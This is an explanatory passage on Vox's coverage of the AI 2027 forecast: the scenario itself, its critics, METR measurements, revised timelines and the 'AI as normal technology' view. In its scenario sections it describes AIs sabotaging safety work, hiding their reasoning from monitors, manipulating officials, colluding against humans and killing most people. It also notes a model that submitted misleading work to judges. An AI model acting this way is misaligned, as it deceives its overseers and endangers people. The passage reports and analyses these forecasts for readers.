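# Vox's Future Perfect on AI 2027: the 2025 articles by Kelsey Piper and Sigal Samuel

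## The Vox article and the forecast it assessed

AI 2027 is a forecast about artificial intelligence, written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it on 3 April 2025. In the story, an American company puts AI systems to work on AI research, the research speeds up, and by December 2027 the company has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at essentially every intellectual task. The story has two endings, one in which humans stay in control and one in which nearly everyone dies.

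Seven weeks later the journalist Kelsey Piper took the forecast to a general audience in Vox's *One chilling forecast of our AI future is getting wide attention* (2025). The full title ends with a question, "How realistic is it?" A syndicated listing dates the article 23 May 2025, and it first ran in the newsletter of Future Perfect, a section of Vox. Piper was then a staff writer there and has since moved to The Argument, according to the wiki entry *Kelsey Piper*, which describes Future Perfect as covering its subjects from the perspective of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources. (Sigal Samuel's 2025 Vox article, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview.*, is a separate piece about a book.)

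### The article's opening

Piper begins by supposing that AI keeps improving at its recent pace for a few more years. In the past few years, AI went from producing a few reasonable sentences to producing think-tank reports of reasonable quality, from writing no code to writing mediocre code on a small code base, and from making surreal pictures to making convincing fake video and audio clips. Companies are spending billions of dollars to push further.

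The second supposition is that later in 2025 a company increases its focus on one of the most economically valuable uses of AI, improving AI research. It designs a bigger model specifically to train other models, which helps it pull ahead of its competitors. In 2026 it releases AIs that handle a wide range of tasks reasonably well and work more or less as an "employee".

The two suppositions are separate, and someone could accept the first and doubt the second. Progress could continue at its recent pace for years with human researchers doing all the work. An AI that trains other AIs would be a new cause of progress and would probably speed it up. *AI 2027* makes much the same distinction. Its forecast through the end of 2026 mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 it revises those trends upward because AI has begun to accelerate the research,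 and it describes this later part as much less predictable. The opening of the *Vox* article stays within the earlier, more predictable part of the forecast.

### Who wrote AI 2027, and how

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has five authors. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote an earlier, rougher scenario in which he predicted models that reason in written steps, American export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. He also got many things wrong, as the group admits. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the others' material to make it readable, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* he disclaims any credit for the forecast.

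The group spent nearly a year refining hundreds of predictions before turning them into a narrative, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and did it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They say they were aiming for accuracy and were not recommending anything.

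### From unreliable agents to automated research

AI 2027 centres on OpenBrain, a fictional company invented to avoid singling out a real one. Its competitors are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025 the first AI agents can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but they bungle many tasks and few people use them. Coding agents do better. Late in the year OpenBrain builds the largest datacenters in the world and trains Agent-1, which it makes especially good at AI research because the company that automates its own research fastest should pull away from the others. Agent-1 is the AI trainer in the opening of Piper's article.

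AI 2027 uses a progress multiplier to track how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than it would with humans alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain does in one week the research that would take humans alone a week and a half.

| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems fast; poor at long tasks | 1.5 |
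| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches top human experts at building and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Outdoes the best human coders, faster and more cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, about 250,000 copies | Does most of the research, with a few humans still adding ideas | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Outdoes every human at AI research | 50 |

The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates make up about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI as a whole improve about five times faster. Extra labour also speeds up research less than proportionally, because experiments still need chips and time, and each additional coder helps less than the last. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working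 at thirty times normal speed, but research goes only four times faster.

The multiplier keeps climbing because OpenBrain uses each gain to fix the next weakness. Agent-3 codes superbly but has poor research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Since coding is now easy, the company can produce many training exercises that teach research taste. By September this has led to Agent-4, whose 300,000 copies think about fifty times faster than people. Forecasters call this feedback an intelligence explosion. It has limits even in the story. With a multiplier of 100, OpenBrain would make five or ten years' worth of ordinary discoveries in a few weeks, then run into the diminishing returns that human researchers would have met later.

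### The theft, and the memo

In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power in 2026, and its leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence services think they can steal OpenBrain's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) perhaps only once, so they wait for a better model. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2. They use an insider's administrator credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy about 4% of the file from each. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours, and a copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic raises the alarm too late.

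DeepCent gains less from this than one might expect, because it lacks chips and still moves at half OpenBrain's pace. The larger effect is on American decisions, because whenever someone proposes slowing down, others can now answer that China is only a couple of months behind. *se gyges response to ai 2027* objects that an arms race with a Chinese company drives most of the text, and that readers will come away believing it matters enormously who builds superintelligence first. The first claim seems right, but the second fits poorly with the race ending, in which OpenBrain wins and Americans don't benefit at all.

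The reason is that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. AI 2027 attributes this to Agent-4's training. OpenBrain trains it mainly to succeed at hard tasks and only a little to be honest. Where answers are easy to check, the training can reward honesty. Elsewhere it rewards any claim that looks honest, whether or not it is.

By this point people can no longer follow what the AIs are thinking, either. Earlier models reasoned in written words. Agent-3 and Agent-4 reason in "neuralese", passing long lists of numbers back into the network. These lists could carry more than a thousand times as much information as text, but humans can't read them. AI 2027 acknowledges that if the first AIs to automate research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".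 It also suggests alternatives to neuralese that might serve the same purpose in the story, such as AIs that learn to pass hidden messages in innocent-looking English. Even so, a reader who doubts neuralese has good reason to doubt everything after September.

Agent-4 comes under suspicion when Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to it improves its work on some safety tasks, as if it had been using its abilities to spoil that work. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting activity related to deception and takeover. Each finding could have an innocent explanation. The safety researchers write a memo, a whistleblower leaks it to *The New York Times* in October 2027, and the government sets up a committee with OpenBrain's leaders to decide whether the company should keep using Agent-4.

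### The race ending and the slowdown ending

The story splits into two endings here. In the race ending, which the AI Futures Project wrote first, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. Agent-5 gains power by giving very good advice, trading favours and making itself indispensable to senators and generals. The authors deliberately avoid superhuman mind control, and they think the plot would hold even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. They write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control.

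In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own military in 2028 that the other side is building terrible weapons, while privately agreeing to back each other against the humans. Both countries set aside zones for robot factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. The scenario ends in 2030, when Consensus-1, a superintelligence that has replaced the two rival systems, finds humanity in the way of its factories and solar panels. It uses biological weapons to kill most people within hours and drones to hunt down the survivors.

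Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that scenarios of this sort devote tens of thousands of words to computer science and then cover human extinction in two or three vague paragraphs. Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, thinks their writers treat the physical world like a computer that a clever enough intruder can hack, when moving the materials for a machine civilisation around the globe would be slow and hard to hide. The complaint about proportion is fair, but it weakens the plot less than it might seem to, because in the story humans lose control two years before the killing starts. Slower factories would delay the killing, but preventing it would also require someone to notice in time and still be able to switch the machines off.

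The slowdown ending starts from the same committee, with the same misaligned Agent-4 and the same worrying concentration of power. The safety team has already described the alternative, which is to shelve Agent-4, return to Agent-3, and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even if that system is less capable. The race ending depicts what seemed most plausible to the writers, while the slowdown ending depicts what they thought would most likely leave humans in control, so readers who take the two endings as equally likely have misread the forecast. AI 2027 does not endorse the slowdown ending as a plan, though it prefers that ending's central choice to the one in the race ending.

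### Why the likeliest year can still be too early

Despite the scenario's title, Kokotajlo and the other authors expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) somewhat later than 2027. They explain in a footnote that the story depicts something like their mode, the single most likely year, and that their median, the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is later. The invented figures below show how far apart the mode and median can be.

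| Year AGI arrives | Chance | Chance that it has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 18% | 24% |
| 2028 | 13% | 37% |
| 2029 | 9% | 46% |
| 2030 | 7% | 53% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 73% |
| Later or never | 27% | – |

The mode is 2027, at 18%, and no other year comes close. The median is 2030, when the running total first passes one half. Someone with these beliefs would still give odds of about three to one against AGI arriving by the end of 2027. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape, because an invention can't arrive in the past but can be delayed for decades.

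All the forecasters behind the scenario ranked 2027 among the most likely years for a superhuman coder, an AI that does all the programming of an AI company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply. Yet Lifland's median was 2030, and Alexander's announcement carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". A note near the top of the scenario now explains the difference between the most likely year and the median, but the group added it only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication, and the title was always likely to get more attention than a note. The group has since moved its dates both earlier and later. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that in November 2026 the group expected a superhuman AI researcher sometime in 2027.

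The chance that a story has the right year is also separate from the chance that it has the right plot. If a story has five turns and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a chance of about 17%. Lifland makes a similar point in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, recalling that the group gave one specific element of the story perhaps a 10 or 20% chance. Lifland says an AI's exact goal is so hard to predict that any particular guess will probably be wrong. The AI Futures Project starts its tabletop exercises from April 2027 in the story, after the theft and the superhuman coder, because it regards that as the last point that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction.

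AI 2027 makes a separate claim about the speed of events, and this one is roughly the authors' median guess. Over the course of 2027, the AIs in the scenario go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. The authors add that this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. A critic who expects the superhuman coder in 2032 disagrees with them about the date but may still agree that superintelligence would follow within the year.

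## Whether AI could automate AI research by 2027

Without its characters and plot, AI 2027 is an argument with four premises:

1. By early 2027, AI can do the programming in AI research.
2. Automating the programming speeds up the research as a whole.
3. Each gain helps to produce the next, and this goes on for a long way before scarce computing power or slow experiments stop it.
4. The resulting AIs may be misaligned, and people may not notice in time.

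The date depends mostly on the claim about programming. The claims about research and compounding settle how fast things move afterwards.

### When AI could take over the programming

The original forecast used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives AIs software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. A stricter version requires 80%. The AI Futures Project started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, assumed that it would double in four and a half months, and calculated when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while another forecaster thought six weeks would be enough.

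At a steady four and a half months per doubling, the horizon takes nearly four years to reach six weeks and about six years to reach ten years. Neither would happen by 2027. The early dates needed further assumptions, including an odd one to which each forecaster gave roughly a 40% chance, that every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times are then 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. Their sum never exceeds 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would get there at the same moment as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. The answer from this part of the model therefore depended far more on the assumed 10% than on the abilities of real AIs in 2025. The first version of the model included no uncertainty about that number.

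A defender can say that the curve only has to be roughly right for a few years, and that some speeding up is plausible, since someone who can manage a one-month project may need few new skills for a two-month one. That seems fair, but it doesn't justify the 10% figure. The group added uncertainty about the rate in mid-2025, agreed to drop one of its supporting arguments, and released a new model that December. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) themselves wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon a fully automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

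Their favourite method now uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. It assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that AI could replace the programmers at an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the method predicts that AI could replace them in May 2028.

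The evidence for the starting value is poor. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4. But the starting value affects the date less than the doubling time does. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, an uplift of 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and an uplift of 4 moves it to autumn 2027. Doubling every ten months instead of five would move it to early 2030. Lifland and colleagues also tried a method based on AI companies' revenue, and were somewhat encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is only mildly encouraging, because the same few people chose the inputs to all three.

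The time-horizon trend has held up well. In March 2025, the best AI had a 50% horizon of about an hour. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

Statisticians have found faults in METR's time horizons, though none that would move the forecast dates very far. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Above 30 minutes, a task's difficulty for AI tracks the time it takes people much better. ErnestScribbler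 (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time shifted by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is a little over four months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

A bigger doubt is whether test tasks resemble real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents inside the company completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task, and a superhuman coder would have to do all of them. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding, the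 programming needed to run finished models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue against the whole family of forecasts. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon for comparable models, and that the path in AI 2027 is 111 times too high. For the best models of September, METR's trend implies a time horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes inside OpenAI.

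This is the best empirical objection to the forecast so far, but the 80% threshold makes it look stronger than it is. Some tasks researchers give an agent may be impossible or badly described, and a few of those are enough to keep its success rate below 80%. At 50% the gap is smaller. OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours, and METR's best horizon is 27 hours, so the tests overstate the horizon on real work by a factor of about ten. If both horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the one on real work would be about a year behind. Naam doubts that they will, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied. Four months is a short time to measure a trend, but if Naam is right, the delay will keep growing.

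### From faster programming to faster research

Programming is only part of research, and AI still has poor research taste. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AIs to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. The AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI hard on work whose answers a computer can check, but it is much less clear how to train it to choose a research direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern". It added that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with the company's measures of coding and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks, and that people still set the priorities.

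Until recently there was little direct evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research as a whole. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supplied some. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

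Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Algorithms account for only about half of progress, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, AI 2027's progress multiplier has to reach 3 for the total to double (half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a similar 2.5 to 3 and widens it to 2 to 3 for uncertainty. Cotra also accounts for the computing power researchers need for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra settles on a labour speed-up of about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

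Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. Hardly anyone outside has seen it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figure still public, which is that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks are growing about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence limits 1.5 and 2.8). The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. The index also measures well-specified tasks, at which AI is improving fastest. So research at one leading company has probably sped up noticeably, and AI is probably the main reason, but outsiders have to take the factor of two largely on trust.

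### Whether the gains compound

A one-off doubling would bring superintelligence closer without producing an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to make the next one come sooner, even as the easy ideas run out. Suppose that AI takes six months to double in ability, by some measure. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, five doublings take about 20 months. If each takes 20% more, they take about 45. Whether progress speeds up or slows down can therefore depend on a modest difference in how fast ideas get harder to find, and nobody has measured that rate well.

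In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation of 27 November, Patel (2026) asked Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, how soon to expect superintelligence. Erdil said they differed mainly in how much they believed in a "software-only singularity". In that scenario, a company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed supply of data. Better AIs use the chips more efficiently for research, and this feedback continues until the company has made perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of this in the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and expects present weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn, to disappear once AI does all the research.

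The AI Futures Project usually responds to concerns about scarce chips by saying that clever researchers get more out of the chips they have, which is true, but those researchers still have to run experiments to find out how. The METR assessment found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI). This counts in Kokotajlo's favour, but a bottleneck that only slows research at ten times the old pace would be hard to see at twice the old pace. The AI Futures Project's own model now accounts for the fact that a company has to train a new AI before it can benefit from most new ideas, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

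Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities weren't very far apart and that either one should alarm people. Patel had expected more disagreement.

### Whether the AIs would be misaligned

The premise about misalignment is only that the AIs *may* have the wrong goals. Kokotajlo goes further and believes that misaligned AIs will probably be running things within a few years unless companies slow down a lot. Current AIs are mostly pleasant and helpful, which is some evidence against misalignment, and Patel lists how much weight to give this as another crux of the conversation. But it doesn't settle the matter, because people can still check most of what current AIs do, and AI 2027 is about AIs trained on work that people can no longer check.

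Erdil and Kokotajlo also discussed whether misalignment would slow the research down. The idea has some merit, because an AI that fakes results or quietly takes shortcuts is a bad researcher, and a company that can't trust its AIs has to keep people to check them. The slowdown would delay the dangerous stage without making it safe, and it would help least against an AI that does honest work on everything except safety.

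### A story in which nothing goes wrong

The 2027 story requires all four premises to be true, just as it requires each event in its plot to happen. If each premise has an 80% chance, the chance that all four are true is about 41%, and adding a deadline lowers it further. This is a good objection to confidence in the 2027 story. It is a weaker objection to the general worry, because a premise that fails in 2027 could come true in 2031, and AI could become dangerous in ways the scenario leaves out. Dividing almost any forecast into enough steps can also make it look unlikely.

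*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a sympathetic response published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects more specifically that the scenario is "unrealistically smooth". (The institute has warned about superintelligence for many years, though the post gives only its author's views.) The AI 2027 team wrote its story one plausible step at a time. People who plan building projects this way finish late, because something unexpected happens even though each step looks fine. A war over Taiwan, new tariffs on chips and a scandal at a leading company are each unlikely, but some such event is quite likely. Surprises can also speed things up, but not by as much as bad ones can slow them down.

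The remedy isn't obvious, since adding a particular war would make the story feel more realistic but also make it less likely to come true. MIRI's author therefore treats the scenario as the most likely single story, puts the middle of the range around 2030 or 2031, and predicts that in hindsight people will think the story was too fast. The author's own version is only slightly slower, with tighter bottlenecks. One of these, which AI 2027 leaves out, is that coordinating the AI workforce takes up more and more of the computing power as the workforce grows.

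### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

The first formal check seemed to confirm this. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened. They gave each prediction a pace, where 100% means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 50% means half as fast. Grouping the predictions by category gave overall paces of 58–66%, and they settled on roughly 65%. The individual predictions had a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought these figures were a worse guide. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, including the one that agents would impress in demonstrations but struggle to find users.

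The results varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had 85% by mid-2025. The best AI scored 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025. In the story the leading company got there in June.
- METR's 80% time horizon ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had actually published, which contained an error.
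- The speed-up of AI research from AI was well behind, at about 17% of what the scenario had for that date.

The last item matters most for the automation argument, but averaging it with revenue and data centres hides it. The group attributed the shortfall mainly to having overestimated the speed-up from AI in early 2025, when the story begins.

The scenario came out in April 2025, and its takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, fills 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would start after 32 months and end after 51, running from about December 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026 the authors added a note that newer data suggested a pace of about 75%, which would put the takeoff 28 to 44 months after publication, from August 2027 to December 2028. In August they widened the estimate to 70–90%.

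Lifland and Kokotajlo did not use the stretched calendar as their forecast. They expected computing power for training and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which would slow progress before accounting for any help from AI. This adjustment moved the 65% takeoff in their model to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Another problem with stretching the calendar is that the predictions for 2025 mostly test ordinary trends, while the takeoff depends on feedback that had barely begun. A slow 2025 could therefore have come before either a fast or a slow 2027.

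### The authors' changing dates

The group publishes revised dates every few months. Until August 2026, these were mostly for the arrival of an automated coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In November, the group switched to a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

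| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

The dates at the top were later than those the group held when it published AI 2027, so for a while its forecasts were moving later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why they then moved earlier. New models did well on a new version of METR's test, and Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one, after being impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That last change was a judgement about where to set the threshold, and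 a sceptic can fairly complain that it conveniently favoured an earlier date. The ranges stayed very wide. In August, Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

The November change was much more abrupt. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Lifland had not expected even the automated coder until 2030.

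Their biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. They calculate that it implies AI is speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of AI 2027. The lead depends on how the figure is converted. With the even split between algorithms and computing power, 1.7 corresponds to a progress multiplier of 2.4. AI 2027 has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so reality would be about on schedule. With either conversion, the measure that had been furthest behind in February had caught up.

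Lifland and colleagues checked the new date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's reported levels of automation gave late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of their uplift gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's figure, and a later date when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. These methods are less independent than they look, because they draw heavily on data from one company.

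Even under the most aggressive version of their model in August, a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance. A result that surprising suggests the model was wrong, and the authors look for the mistake in it, but it is also some reason to suspect the measurement, particularly since METR's range begins at 1.3. Moving the dates forward was reasonable, but moving Lifland's by more than two years relies heavily on evidence that the public can't examine.

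By the end of the month, Kokotajlo told Patel that AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, with 2028 and 2029 as the alternatives. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AIs will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and robots will be able to fold laundry at about human speed.

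## The case that AI is a normal technology

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how soon AI will do AI research by itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the date matters less than that debate implies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute two weeks after AI 2027 came out, they argue that AI will take decades to transform society, even if the technology improves very quickly. Samuel's Vox article contrasts this view with the doomers' book.

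"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed a great deal. It intends the phrase as a description, a prediction and a prescription: AI is a tool now, it will remain one for as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan, and people should treat it as one and stay in control of it. The paper argues that doing so requires neither drastic laws nor scientific breakthroughs. Someone can accept the description and reject the prediction, as AI 2027 roughly does. The prediction also depends partly on the prescription, because people are more likely to stay in control if they insist on it.

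### Why inventions take so long to matter

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of a method from the products that use it, and both from diffusion, the spread of those products through firms, institutions and daily life. In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method, an AI code editor as a product, and people who use AI to make simple apps as early adopters. He says society adapts later, perhaps to a world where everyone has software tailored to them.

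Each stage has its own delays. The company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to predict the disease from the treatment. Developers have to find mistakes like this to turn a good method into a good product, and in medicine the search has to be slow and careful.

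A technology that works can still take decades to raise productivity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed it gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines. They also had to change how they hired and trained workers and give them more autonomy. They could only find out what worked by trying it, and better dynamos wouldn't have sped up these changes much.

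Early figures for AI fitted the pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the comparison, arguing that nobody has to rebuild an office to use a chatbot and that a lawyer can consult one much as they would a paralegal. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious institutions, when the boldest users will determine how quickly AI is adopted.

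Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) answers that giving people access to a technology is not the same as diffusion. Most American doctors in one survey used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day. One side mostly counts people who use AI at all, while the other mostly measures how much people rely on it. The second measure is more useful for the economy as a whole, but less useful for judging a forecast in which a few heavy users matter most.

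### What freelance work shows

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that tests exaggerate how useful AI is. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam rewards recalling the law, and much of a lawyer's work is harder to grade. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that avoids much of this problem. It gives AI agents 240 real projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), and range from designing a ring to animating an advertisement. Human judges decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

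In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best score at 15.8% in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for that model in November. On 240 projects, successes rose from 6 to about 99. Better test conditions explain some of the rise. By July, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a budget of $50 or $150, and a second AI that criticised its work before submission. But the previous model in Anthropic's table, Fable 5.1, scores 17.9%, so the newer model probably accounts for most of the latest jump.

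Human judges still matter. The Center built an automated judge that scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, when people had scored it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like the picture, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file.

The index bears on the claim that AI's abilities are slow to become useful products. The best AI still fails on most projects, but the gap between abilities and useful products has narrowed very fast. AI does no worse on projects that take people longer, so METR's time horizons don't apply to this kind of work. In July, AI still couldn't do some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music.

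Diffusion is a separate premise, because the index measures what clients would accept, not what they buy. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. So far, this looks more like workers moving to new tasks than a collapse in demand for workers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), Thompson sided with Narayanan and Kapoor on jobs. Growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

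The premise about diffusion has held up better than the one about useful products, but it hasn't faced a hard test yet. Thompson wrote when the best AI could do less than a tenth of these projects, and a model released in November will take a while to affect employment figures, whichever side is right.

### Capability without power

The argument about safety is mostly separate from the one about the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor dislike the word "superintelligence" because they think what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another of these tools, so they think the right comparison is between AI and people who use AI.

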